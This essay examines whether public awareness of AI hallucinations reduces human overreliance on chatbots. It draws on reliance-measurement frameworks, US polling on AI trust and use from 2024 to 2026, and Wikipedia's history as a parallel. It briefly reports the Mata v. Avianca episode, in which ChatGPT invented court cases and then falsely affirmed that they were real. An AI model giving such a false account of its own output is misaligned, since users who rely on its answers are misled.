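# Will Public Awareness of AI Errors Reduce Overreliance?

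## What does the prediction claim, and what would count as overreliance?

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or not checking it when a check would have been worth the effort. Psychologists and engineers studied the same failure in older automated systems for decades before chatbots such as ChatGPT reached the general public. Chatbots run on large language models, which generate fluent text on almost any subject. Some of that text is invented, and this is usually called hallucination. A well-known example is a citation to a court case that does not exist.

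Many people expect overreliance to shrink because users who have heard often enough that chatbots make things up will start checking the answers and stop accepting the bad ones. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, expressed this hope in May 2023, after lawyers in a New York injury suit, *Mata v. Avianca*, filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, he pointed out that every ChatGPT page already carried a notice about inaccurate information, but that users ignore such notices. He wrote that people do respond to stories, and he hoped that this one would "inoculate a lot of lawyers and other professionals against making similar mistakes". Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), a post about a database that by then listed 116 such court cases, he wrote that he had "naively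 assumed" this.

There were reasons for this hope. About seven weeks before the *Mata* story broke, Willison (2023) had argued in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* that people who do not know about hallucination are certain to be misled, and that the impression of an all-knowing machine weakens the more time a person spends with one. He used the tools daily and wanted others to use them well rather than avoid them. In March 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, thought that much of this learning had already happened. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he said that people "seem to really understand" that the models hallucinate some of the time and that they have to check anything critical. Fridman had just suggested that people would check less and less as the models got better.

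The strongest form of the prediction is that as people learn about AI errors from news, warnings or their own experience of being misled, they will accept a smaller share of the wrong answers they receive while still accepting the right ones. This could be true even if people use AI more than before and still miss some errors.

### Awareness, use, trust and reliance

Arguments about the prediction often fail to distinguish four things that researchers measure in different ways. Awareness is knowing that a tool makes errors. Researchers can measure it with surveys or create it in experiments by warning a randomly chosen half of the participants. Use is how often people turn to a tool, which usage logs record and surveys estimate. Trust is the belief or feeling that people can depend on a tool's output, and researchers usually measure it with rating scales. Reliance is acting on the output,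 so researchers have to measure it by observing what people do.

People can rely more on a source they trust less. In the interviews and think-aloud sessions of *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students credited their instructors with far more knowledge than AI, yet relied more on AI because social barriers kept them from asking people. People can also use AI more without overrelying on it. The software engineers in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) generally kept verifying the code that language models wrote for them, even as their search for information centered increasingly on those models.

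In 2025, Altman said that people have "a very high degree of trust in ChatGPT" although it hallucinates, NDTV reported. This and his earlier statement to Fridman could both be true, because the earlier one was about awareness and the later one was about trust. Neither statement shows how often people accept wrong answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people taking advice from AI and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the right advice. A person may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it but have to use it anyway.

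### How researchers measure overreliance

Current definitions treat overreliance as behavior. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define it as relying on language models beyond their warranted capabilities, either by accepting incorrect output or by inappropriately handing over decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats that definition and gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Underreliance, the opposite error, is rejecting correct output. It can result from algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative.

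Most experiments measure these errors in two steps. A participant answers a question alone, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. The first answer is needed because a person who agrees with the AI may have reached the same conclusion independently. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this into a formal definition, in which the level of reliance γ is a conditional probability:

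γ = Pr(*a* = *y*<sup>AI</sup> | *y*<sup>AI</sup> ≠ *y*<sup>H</sup>)

Here *a* is the person's final choice, *y*<sup>AI</sup> is the AI's recommendation and *y*<sup>H</sup> is the person's own judgment. γ is the probability that the person goes with the AI when the two differ. For numerical estimates, a continuous measure called the weight of advice shows how far the person moves toward the AI's figure. Someone who first guesses 100, sees the AI's figure of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5.

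None of this shows whether following the AI was a good idea, so researchers split the disagreements by who was right. Suppose a participant starts out wrong on 50 questions where the AI is right, and switches to the correct answer on 40 of them. Their relative AI reliance is 80%. On another 20 questions, the participant starts out right and the AI is wrong, and the participant keeps the correct answer on only 5. Their relative self-reliance is 25%. The AI helped this participant overall, since they gained 40 correct answers and lost 15, but they still adopted the AI's mistakes on 15 of the 20 questions they had initially answered correctly.

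Overall accuracy can therefore rise without any gain in discernment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a case in which people relied on an AI more without discerning better. Their 240 participants judged used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. Some participants could see the two assessments separately. The researchers had arranged the examples so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right. Participants who saw agreement still followed the AI more, on its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

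For the prediction to hold, people must become better calibrated, meaning that how much they rely on a tool more closely matches how reliable it is in each case. Matching its average reliability is not enough. Someone who accepts a random 90% of the answers from a tool that is right 90% of the time still accepts nine in ten of the wrong answers. To measure calibration, a researcher compares how often people accept answers of a given kind with how often those answers are correct.

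Researchers disagree about whether accepting a wrong answer from an AI is always a mistake. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) describe a hypothetical task on which a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who defers to the AI is behaving sensibly, but in the rare cases when the AI is wrong, the same behavior counts as overreliance under the usual definition. Fok and Weld call that definition outcome-graded and prefer a strategy-graded one, under which reliance is appropriate when the person had reason to expect the AI to do better. This is a good objection when judging individuals, but outcome grading remains the practical way to count how many errors get through, which is what matters to a patient or a court. The objection also implies that leaving answers unchecked may be reckless with a tool that errs one time in ten but reasonable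 with one that errs one time in ten thousand.

All of these measures are harder to apply to chatbots. Most come from experiments in which an AI offers a single label or number and the person accepts or rejects it. A chatbot's answer may be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, and its influence builds up over many exchanges, sometimes on questions with no correct answer. They suggest planting known errors in a model's output and recording how often people accept them, as well as behavior such as whether people open the cited sources.

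### The five links

For awareness to stop a wrong answer, five things have to happen in order.

1. The person knows that the tool makes errors.
2. The person believes that this particular answer may be wrong.
3. The person checks it against something independent of the tool.
4. The check turns up the error.
5. The person acts on the finding, by correcting or discarding the answer.

News stories directly affect only the first link, and the prediction fails if any other link fails, however well known the errors become. A made-up example shows how the losses compound. Suppose 95% of users know that the tool errs, and 30% of those doubt a given wrong answer. If 60% of the doubters check, 80% of the checks find the error, and 95% of the people who find it act on it, users stop 13% of the wrong answers. Raising awareness from 95% to 100% would bring that to just under 14%. Doubling the share of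 aware users who doubt the wrong answer, from 30% to 60%, would bring it to 26%.

The *Mata* case failed at more than one link. The first failed because the lawyer who did the research, as he told the court, had been unaware that ChatGPT's content could be false. But, as Willison recounts, someone also asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were. This was not a real check because it used no source independent of the tool. A lawyer who had heard all about hallucination could have made this second mistake as easily as one who had not.

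*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review, describes a similar sequence, separating skepticism about an answer, attempts to verify it, successful verification and reliance. A person can be skeptical and never check, or check and miss the error. The review also describes an experiment, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), in which 77 people did everyday tasks with a language model whose answers contained planted misinformation. One habit of the heavy overreliers was to hesitate over the false material and then accept it despite their doubt.

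Evidence this detailed is scarce. Nearly all of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate measure reliance, but only six look at verification and two at skepticism. So when an intervention fails, the published result seldom shows which step in the chain failed. A fall in reliance doesn't prove that every step worked either, since people can reject all of a tool's answers without checking any of them. That reduces overreliance but increases underreliance, whereas the strong form of the prediction is that overreliance will fall without underreliance rising.

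### Why growing use settles nothing

Suppose a group of users receives 1,000 AI answers in one year, 10% of them are wrong, and the users accept 95% of the wrong ones. The next year they ask twice as many questions and the tool's error rate falls to 3%, but they still accept 95% of the wrong answers. A third column shows a different second year, in which use grows fivefold and the users become more careful.

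| | Year one | Year two | Year two, with more use and more care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers received | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Share wrong | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 60 | 150 |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| Errors that get through | 95 | 57 | 120 |

The number of errors that get through is the number of answers, times the share that are wrong, times the share of wrong answers that users accept. The prediction is only about that last share. In the middle column, use has doubled and harm has fallen by 40%, assuming every error does equal damage, but only because a smaller share of the tool's answers are wrong. Users are no more discerning. In the last column, users have become more discerning, but harm has risen.

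Growing use of AI neither confirms nor refutes the prediction. People who know that a tool errs may use it more because it has improved, or because they have learned which answers to check. Raw counts of mishaps are inconclusive for the same reason. Ibrahim and colleagues used language models to label 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents from 2015 to 2025, and found that reports involving overreliance rose as AI spread. More use would produce that rise even if users were just as careful as before.

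The acceptance rate is harder to interpret when the tool is changing. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes tools that may hallucinate less but whose remaining errors appear in polished, mostly correct text. If errors are harder to spot in year two than in year one, users who still accept 95% of them may have become somewhat better at catching them. A fair comparison holds the difficulty of the errors constant, and planting errors is useful mainly because it makes this possible.

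### What evidence would settle it

The prediction would be supported if people who had learned about AI errors accepted fewer planted errors than people who had not, while accepting just as many correct answers. Random assignment would make the evidence much stronger, because people who follow news about AI failures probably differ in other ways from those who do not. The effect would also have to last longer than a few weeks, since Willison's word "inoculate" implies lasting protection.

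*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) reports an experiment that showed part of this pattern. A warning led participants to rate hallucinated content as less accurate but did not change their ratings of genuine content, so they became more discerning rather than more suspicious of everything. The warning also increased dislike of the hallucinated content but did not discourage participants from liking or sharing it, so their improved judgment carried over only partly into their behavior.

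Two results would count against the prediction. First, people who know about AI errors might accept wrong answers as often as people who do not. Second, awareness might lower acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. Overreliance would then fall, consistent with weaker versions of the prediction, but users would be no better at telling which answers to doubt and would reject more correct ones.

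## Do people know that AI makes mistakes, and do they use it less?

Most Americans doubt much of the information AI gives them, but more of them use it each year. Pollsters rarely ask outright whether people know that AI makes mistakes, so most evidence on awareness comes from questions about confidence and trust. A Pew Research Center survey of US adults, conducted August 24–30, 2026, came closest to asking directly. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 35% of those surveyed get news from chatbots at least rarely, and 57% of that group say they see inaccurate information there at least sometimes.

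These people have noticed errors, or think they have, and still get some news from chatbots. The figure excludes errors that nobody noticed and people who saw so many errors that they stopped using chatbots for news.

### How much people trust what AI produces

How much people say they trust AI depends heavily on how pollsters ask. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 US adults in March 2026 and asked how much of the time they thought they could trust information generated by AI. In total, 21% chose at least "most of the time" (3% "almost all of the time" and 18% "most of the time"), while 49% chose "only some of the time" and 27% "hardly ever". NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked 1,090 adults on November 7–9, 2025, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" According to its *AI Adoption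 Report* (2026), half had at least some trust (5% a lot and 45% some), while 31% had not much and 19% none.

The two results are compatible. Someone who takes recipes from a chatbot but looks up its medical claims could honestly answer "some" to NORC and "only some of the time" to Quinnipiac, and would count as trusting in one poll and distrusting in the other. "Only some of the time" is also a reasonable answer about a tool that is sometimes wrong, so a well-calibrated user might well choose it, as might someone who accepts every answer despite feeling vaguely uneasy.

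A third poll, AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), asked directly about reliability. In its survey of 1,036 adults from July 29 to August 10, 2026, only 9% had a high degree of confidence in the reliability and accuracy of chatbot answers and AI search results, while 49% were not very or not at all confident. Only 20% thought it easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, which suggests that many people who doubt an answer would not find it easy to check.

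People also trust AI more on some subjects than on others. In a June 2024 poll by KFF, a nonprofit that researches health policy, 54% of adults trusted chatbots at least a fair amount on practical tasks such as cooking and home maintenance, 48% on technology, 29% on health and 19% on politics. If chatbots really are less reliable on health and politics than on cooking, people's trust is roughly calibrated by subject, but that doesn't help them work out which particular answer about their health to doubt.

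### Use has grown anyway

Nearly all pollsters who have repeated a question about AI use have found that use grew. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked about chatbots in general, while KFF (2026) asked about AI as a source of health information and advice. The Rutgers-led survey in *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covers use of any major AI tool. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys software developers every year (reported in the trade magazine ADTmag, 2026). Only the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a decline, between two surveys four months apart.

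| Source | Earlier survey | Later survey | What people reported | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | Summer 2024 | February 17–23, 2026 (5,119 adults) | Using AI chatbots | 33% to 49% |
| Haner | 2025 | August 24–30, 2026 | Getting news from chatbots at least sometimes | 9% to 15% |
| Quinnipiac University | April 2025 | March 19–23, 2026 (1,397 adults) | Having used AI to research topics they are curious about | 37% to 51% |
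| AP-NORC | 2024 | July 29–August 10, 2026 (1,036 adults) | Using chatbots daily | 6% to 11% |
| KFF | June 2024 (2,428 adults) | May 7–31, 2026 (2,480 adults) | Using AI for health information at least monthly | 17% to 29% |
| Rutgers | Late 2024 (4,767 adults) | July 5–August 1, 2026 (5,154 adults) | Having used at least one major AI tool | 50% to 72% |
| ADTmag, on Stack Overflow | 2024 | May 29–June 23, 2025 (49,009 responses) | Using AI tools for development, or planning to | 76% to 84% |
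| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17–March 20, 2026 (1,330 adults) | June 16–July 19, 2026 (1,320 adults) | Using or interacting with AI almost every day in the past month | 22% to 16% |

Only the changes within a row are very informative. Pew found that 24% of adults use chatbots daily, more than twice the AP-NORC figure, although the surveys were less than six months apart. Question wording can also change within a row. In 2024, Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard at least a little about chatbots. In 2026, it reported how many "ever use" one. The older wording also counts people who tried ChatGPT once and never returned, so the change in wording probably did not cause the increase.

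Some of this use is for important matters, such as health. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 1,919 chatbot users on June 22–28, 2026. Half had used a chatbot to figure out what was causing symptoms, 44% to get information about treatments, and 29% to help decide whether to see a doctor. *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (Burke-Garcia, 2025) describes an October 2025 NORC survey of 1,096 adults, which found that 27% had used AI for health information at least once. In the same survey, 6% trusted AI more than their own health care provider, and another 15% trusted it just as much.

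The Annenberg decline is larger than sampling error would usually produce, and 1,241 people answered both times. The share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. But the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 40%, a change within the margin of error. Holidays from school and work may explain part of the drop in daily use, which was steepest among adults under 30, though daily use also fell among people over 65. One summer survey cannot show whether the decline will last.

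As is commonly expected, some people avoid chatbots because of flaws they have seen. Fortune (2024) quoted a 21-year-old Tulane University student who did not use them to find information about candidates or voting because he had noticed he could "bully" them into giving the answers he wanted. But such cases have been too few to stop the growth in chatbot use.

### Did trust fall as use rose?

News coverage has often described the public as using AI more while trusting it less. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* made that claim in its headline about the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, although the article itself described the trust figures as virtually unchanged. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, also described trust as declining, and published a correction on October 4, 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) reported that the share of Americans who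 trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time went from 22% in April 2025 to 21% in March 2026, while the share answering "hardly ever" went from 24% to 27%. Both changes are within the margin of error of 3.3 points. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives did rise, from 44% to 55%, which journalists could easily have mistaken for a decline in trust.

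Other polls of the general public don't show a fall in trust either. In its release on the 2026 survey, AP-NORC (2026) said confidence in AI-generated information had "improved somewhat" since 2024. KFF's polls allow a rough comparison on health. KFF (2026) surveyed 1,343 adults between February 24 and March 2, 2026, and found that 69% of those who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year trusted it to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. Since 29% of adults had used it that way, about 33% of all adults trusted it, which is close to the 29% who did in June 2024.

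Trust in AI has fallen among software developers. In the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, 33% trusted the accuracy of AI output, down from 43% a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025). The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) reports that the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%. Yet 47% of respondents in 2025 were using AI tools every day. Developers work closely with the output and often discover that it is wrong, because the code fails or takes longer to repair than to write. ADTmag describes developers' complaint that the output looks plausible and compiles but still wastes their time.

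Developers provide the best survey evidence that experience of errors can lower trust, and good evidence that lower trust need not mean less use. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) treats this combination of low trust and continued use as the survey's main finding. Our World in Data points out that respondents are not a random sample, since frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. The trust question also does not measure whether developers now let less faulty code through.

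In the general population, people who use AI most trust it most. NORC found that 80% of daily users had at least some trust in AI, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who had never used AI in their personal lives. The pattern also holds across countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG of 48,340 people in 47 countries. In India, China and Nigeria, more than 80% of employees regularly used AI at work, and trust was similarly high. In most of Europe and North America, about half of employees used it regularly, and 40% to 48% trusted it.

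Four in five daily users trust AI, although they must have received more wrong answers than anyone else. This is some evidence against the idea that exposure to errors makes people distrust it. NORC concluded that familiarity appears to build confidence. A survey taken at one moment can't establish that, because people who already trusted AI were more likely to take it up, and people who had bad experiences with it may have become occasional users or stopped. But if errors were putting off large numbers of regular users, so many daily users would be unlikely to still trust it.

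### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results. Soon after Google released them in the US in May 2024, users shared screenshots of summaries that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce and eating a small rock every day. Few AI errors have reached so many people or been so obvious, which makes the episode a fair test of whether ridicule drives users away.

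Google kept its AI search summaries. In February 2026, 60% of adults surveyed by Gottfried and colleagues said they read AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they did not and 10% were unsure. The question covered all search engines, not only Google. AP-NORC found that daily use of AI-powered search results, also across search engines, rose from 7% of adults in 2024 to 15% in 2026.

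These figures are weaker evidence about attitudes than the figures for chatbots. People choose to open ChatGPT, but a search engine shows them its summary whether or not they want it, and avoiding it takes a small effort every time. KFF makes a related point about health information, noting that 68% of adults had used a search engine to look for it in the past year, so many may be reading AI-generated answers they did not seek out. Readers may also remember the glue and reasonably suppose that Google has fixed the problem. A readership survey does not measure how many wrong summaries they accept.

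### How people rate their own ability to spot errors

Many people who doubt AI in general are fairly sure that they would notice when it was wrong. In KFF's May 2026 poll, 56% of all adults were very (14%) or somewhat (42%) confident that they could tell true from false in health information from AI tools or chatbots (KFF, 2026). ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) wrongly attributed the 56% figure to people who use AI for health information. The share was 69% among people who use AI for health at least monthly, and 51% even among those who do so only occasionally or never.

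Confidence may have grown. In June 2024, 42% of adults told KFF they were confident they could tell true chatbot information from false, and 56% were not confident. But that question was about information in general, and people may feel more or less confident about health, so the two results don't establish a trend.

Similarly, in the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 56% were confident they could tell an authentic video from an AI-generated fake, while 28% had shared a video they later found out was AI-generated. The true number must be higher, since people can't report fakes they never discovered. Quinnipiac did not publish how many of the confident respondents had shared a fake.

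Both polls measure only how people see themselves, but the Rutgers researchers also tested what people know. They asked 5,154 adults whether they understood the basics of how AI works, then had them judge whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. Overall, 59% thought they understood the basics, up from 50% in late 2024, and the average score was 48% correct. Among daily users, 82% thought they did, and the average score was 49%. If respondents had to choose one of two answers each time, guessing would have scored about as well. Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the report, concluded that use seems to raise confidence much faster than it raises knowledge.

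This is the best survey evidence that frequent users overrate themselves, but it has limits. The sample came from an opt-in online panel, weighted to resemble the population, so it is less dependable than the random samples of Pew or KFF. Knowing facts about AI is also a different skill from catching a wrong answer. A nurse who cannot explain how a language model works may recognize a dangerous dose that an engineer who can explain it may miss. The result still undermines the assumption that people learn how AI works simply by using it a lot. Overconfidence matters for the prediction because people who feel sure they can spot an error have less reason to check for one.

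### What surveys cannot show

People may distrust AI for reasons other than its errors. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 39% of Americans believe AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. Over the same year, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 73% to 79%, and trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%. But fewer people than in 2023 thought that AI performs worse than humans at driving a car (down seven points), giving financial advice (down six) or giving medical advice (down five).

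Other polls also suggest that accuracy is one worry among several, and not the largest. In the Annenberg surveys, 69% expected AI to harm privacy and data security over the next ten years and 58% expected it to harm employment, compared with 51% for the accuracy of news and information online. Nearly half of the heavy users (49%) also expected AI to harm accuracy, but they used it anyway. Politics also affects confidence in AI. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% in the Rutgers surveys, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence stayed at 46%. Members of both parties had access to the same tools with the same flaws, so a difference in error rates is unlikely to explain these opposite shifts.

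This kind of distrust does little to help people judge individual answers. Someone who dislikes AI companies or fears for their job has a reason to avoid chatbots, but no particular reason to check a citation or a drug interaction when they do use one.

The group of people who use AI also changes from one survey to the next. Suppose half of all adults use AI and 70% of them trust it, while only 20% of non-users do. Overall trust is 45%. A year later, 60% of adults use AI, but errors have reduced trust among users to 62%. Overall trust is still about 45%, because users still trust AI more than non-users do and there are now more of them. A flat trend like Quinnipiac's could therefore hide learning from mistakes, though there may have been none. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and older,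 so the mix of users is certainly changing. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would help. The Annenberg researchers did so, but they asked about AI's effects on society, not trust in its answers.

All of these surveys also depend on what people remember and are willing to report. One in ten adults could not tell Pew whether they had ever read an AI search summary, and others may have answered incorrectly. People may also overstate how carefully they check AI answers, since many people don't like to admit that they accept them without checking.

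The most serious gap is that few surveys measure whether people check AI's answers. In its May 2026 poll, KFF asked how often people verify health information, but only information from social media. Of the adults who use social media for health information, 36% follow up with a doctor to verify it every time or most of the time, and 35% consult another online source that often. For AI, the closest figures are from KFF's earlier 2026 poll, in which 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had used it for mental health advice. Many of them may have been going anyway, since 41% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. An appointment works as a check only if the patient mentions what the chatbot told them or the doctor contradicts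 it by chance. The 42% who did not follow up on physical health advice may have consulted a reliable website, or may have received an answer too harmless to be worth checking.

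## What happened to earlier tools once their errors were famous?

Wikipedia and satellite navigation both became notorious for their errors, and people went on to use both far more. Both have longer records than chatbots. Researchers also watched students use Wikipedia and later logged what millions of readers clicked, a kind of evidence that polls about AI don't provide.

### How Wikipedia's errors became famous

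On May 26, 2005, an anonymous user posted a false biography on Wikipedia of John Seigenthaler, a retired journalist who had been an assistant to Robert Kennedy in the early 1960s. According to the biography, he had once been a suspect in the assassinations of both Robert and John F. Kennedy. Three days later a volunteer editor corrected the spelling of "early" but changed nothing else, and the text stayed up for 132 days in total.

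Seigenthaler (2005), in *A false Wikipedia 'biography'*, told the story to readers of USA Today that November and called Wikipedia "a flawed and irresponsible research tool". Two other websites, Reference.com and Answers.com, had copied the text automatically and kept it for another three weeks. A careful reader who checked Wikipedia against either site would have found the same text and might have taken that as confirmation. The hoaxer was a manager at a Nashville delivery company. According to Page, in *Author apologizes for fake Wikipedia biography*, the hoaxer had meant the text as a joke on a coworker and had thought Wikipedia was some sort of gag encyclopedia.

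Just over two weeks after Seigenthaler's column, the science journal Nature published a comparison that was much more favorable to Wikipedia. Its reporters sent experts pairs of science entries, one from Wikipedia and one from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, without telling them which was which. In the 42 usable reviews, the experts listed 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per entry against three. They found four serious errors in each encyclopaedia. Nature concluded that cases like Seigenthaler's were the exception. Encyclopaedia Britannica disputed the comparison in a published response, complaining that within hours news organizations around the world had declared Wikipedia almost as accurate as Britannica.

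Within one month, the public heard that Wikipedia had published a false accusation of murder against a man and that it was nearly as good as Britannica. Both stories were useful, but neither could help readers decide which articles to doubt. The averages hid large differences between entries. The reviewer of the entries on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev counted 19 errors in Wikipedia's and 8 in Britannica's.

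Several students in a Japanese history course at Middlebury College in Vermont made the same mistake. They said that Jesuits had helped the rebels in a 17th-century rebellion, when the few Jesuits in Japan were in hiding. The students had picked up the claim from Wikipedia while cramming for an exam, The Tech (2007) reported. In 2007, the history department told students that they could not cite Wikipedia or blame it for their mistakes. The Middlebury Campus' *Academic Jury Still Out on Wikipedia* quotes the statement: "Students are responsible for the accuracy of information they provide". The department had discussed banning the site altogether, but its chair thought that students would just ignore a ban, according to History News Network's *Middlebury history department takes a stand against Wikipedia*.

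Teachers who discouraged students from using Wikipedia often used it themselves. Turnitin's *Wikipedia Use Among Teachers* cites a 2013 Pew study in which 87% of teachers used the site, compared with 53% of all adult internet users.

### Wikipedia's readership grew anyway

In February 2007, 36% of American internet users consulted Wikipedia, according to Pew Research Center (2007), which mentioned the "ongoing controversy" about its reliability. *Wikipedia, past and present* (Zickuhr and Rainie, 2011) reported that the share had risen to 53% by May 2010. Among all adults, including those not online, it rose from 25% to 42%.

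The spread of the internet explains only a small part of that rise. The share of adults online grew from 71% to 79%. If 36% of online adults had still been using Wikipedia in 2010, its readers would have made up 28% of all adults. Use was also highest among internet users with a college degree, the people most likely to have heard a professor's warning, and it rose from 50% to 69% in that group. According to The Signpost's *Statistical profiles* (2007), Pew's researchers concluded from the first survey that most people looking for information online cared more about convenience than about extra accuracy.

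Wikipedia was the 37th most visited website when Nature ran its comparison. Over the ten years to December 2025, people viewed its articles 1.9 trillion times, or about 508 million times a day (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026, *Wikipedia at 25*). The hoax and the warnings may have kept some readers away, but not enough to stop its growth. Nobody can know how fast it would have grown without them.

### Few readers checked what they read

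Ericka Menchen-Trevino and Eszter Hargittai of Northwestern University gave 210 American college students online research tasks and recorded what they did. Many students mentioned that their teachers disliked Wikipedia citations, and many knew they should check what they found there. During the tasks, 77% of the 210 students (about 162) used Wikipedia at least once.

Fewer than 25% of those students verified what they had read, according to Hack Education. Verification included clicking on one of the article's references or looking for confirmation on another website. Bruns (2009), in notes on an earlier conference talk about the same study, *Perceptions of Wikipedia's Credibility*, recorded the figure as 27%. If both percentages refer to the students who used Wikipedia, about 120 of them checked nothing.

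Some students did not know how Wikipedia worked, and one believed it hired scholars to write its articles. Others knew but did not use the site's tools for checking an article. Every article has a history page, which records who changed what and when, and a discussion page, where editors argue about disputed points. Hargittai told The Chronicle of Higher Education that none of the 210 students opened either page (*Wikipedia's Editing Process Is Still a Mystery to Students*).

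The study shows that many people don't check, even when they have heard warnings and agree that they should. It does not show that warnings have no effect, because it had no comparison group of students who had never heard any. The researchers did not plant errors, so the accounts of the study do not reveal how many students accepted something false. A student who looked up an uncontroversial fact in a good article may have lost nothing by trusting it.

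Ordinary readers seem to check even less often than the students did. In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020) logged how readers of the English edition used its citations over four weeks in 2019, excluding anyone who edited. Readers clicked on a reference in 0.29% of all page views and 0.13% of those on phones. Of the 24 million web addresses that the articles cited, 93% received no clicks during the month. Desktop readers can also see a reference by holding the mouse over its footnote number, but they did so for more than a second on only 1.4% of page views.

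These rates somewhat understate checking, because the logs missed readers who opened a new tab and searched for the same fact elsewhere. Most people who look up an actor's age also have no reason to verify it. On the other hand, many of the clicks were probably not checks.

The logs show that readers clicked on references more often in lower-quality articles, even when the researchers compared articles of similar length, topic and popularity. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that poor articles often lack the information readers came for, so readers look for it in the sources. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on how people read Wikipedia, interprets the result the same way. Readers would also click this way if they could sense which articles to doubt, but the first explanation is simpler. It also fits the kinds of references readers preferred, since those about births, deaths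 and marriages attracted many clicks, which suggests curiosity more than doubt.

### What the warnings changed

A French survey helps explain why readers who had heard criticism of Wikipedia kept trusting its articles. For *How trust in Wikipedia evolves*, Mothe and Sahut collected questionnaires in 2012 from 841 people aged 11 to 25. Of these, 67.9% had heard or read criticism of the site, and 53.8% had heard it from a teacher. Only 5.7% did not use the site, and some of those had no computer or internet connection at home.

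When asked about their own experience, 92.7% said the information they found on Wikipedia was accurate. Only one of the 841 mentioned finding mistakes when answering the open questions. Those questions were about their perceptions of Wikipedia in general, so others may have noticed errors without mentioning them. Even so, their experience differed greatly from what they had heard. Nature's reviewers had found about four errors in the average science entry, most of them minor, and it took an expert to notice them. A 15-year-old who reads a hundred such entries without noticing an error will naturally conclude that the teacher was exaggerating.

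Mothe and Sahut conclude that students' doubts about Wikipedia came largely from what other people said about it, since their own experience had been good. The doubts grew with education. Only 31.7% of the youngest group, aged 11 to 15, thought their teachers had a poor opinion of Wikipedia, compared with 76.7% of master's students. Master's students also trusted it less for academic work than younger students did. University students still used Wikipedia more often than secondary school pupils did, but they were less willing to admit it. Among students above the youngest group, 50.3% refused to cite Wikipedia in their work, and another 31.7% decided based on the teacher.

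American students made the same distinction between using Wikipedia and citing it. OCLC's *The Wikipedia research conundrum* describes a study in which 175 Florida students, from fourth grade to graduate school, chose sources for a project on Burmese pythons from simulated search results. Of these, 99 mentioned that anyone can edit Wikipedia, and 70 considered this a drawback. More than half of the 99 still chose Wikipedia as a helpful source, close to the 54% among students who had not mentioned open editing. In both groups, only about 27% of those who found Wikipedia helpful would also cite it.

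The students who raised the point did so without prompting, so this compares people who thought about Wikipedia's weakness when choosing with people who did not. Thinking about it made no detectable difference to their choice. Refusing to cite Wikipedia satisfies the teacher but does not protect against its errors, because a wrong date copied without a citation is still wrong and is harder for the reader to trace.

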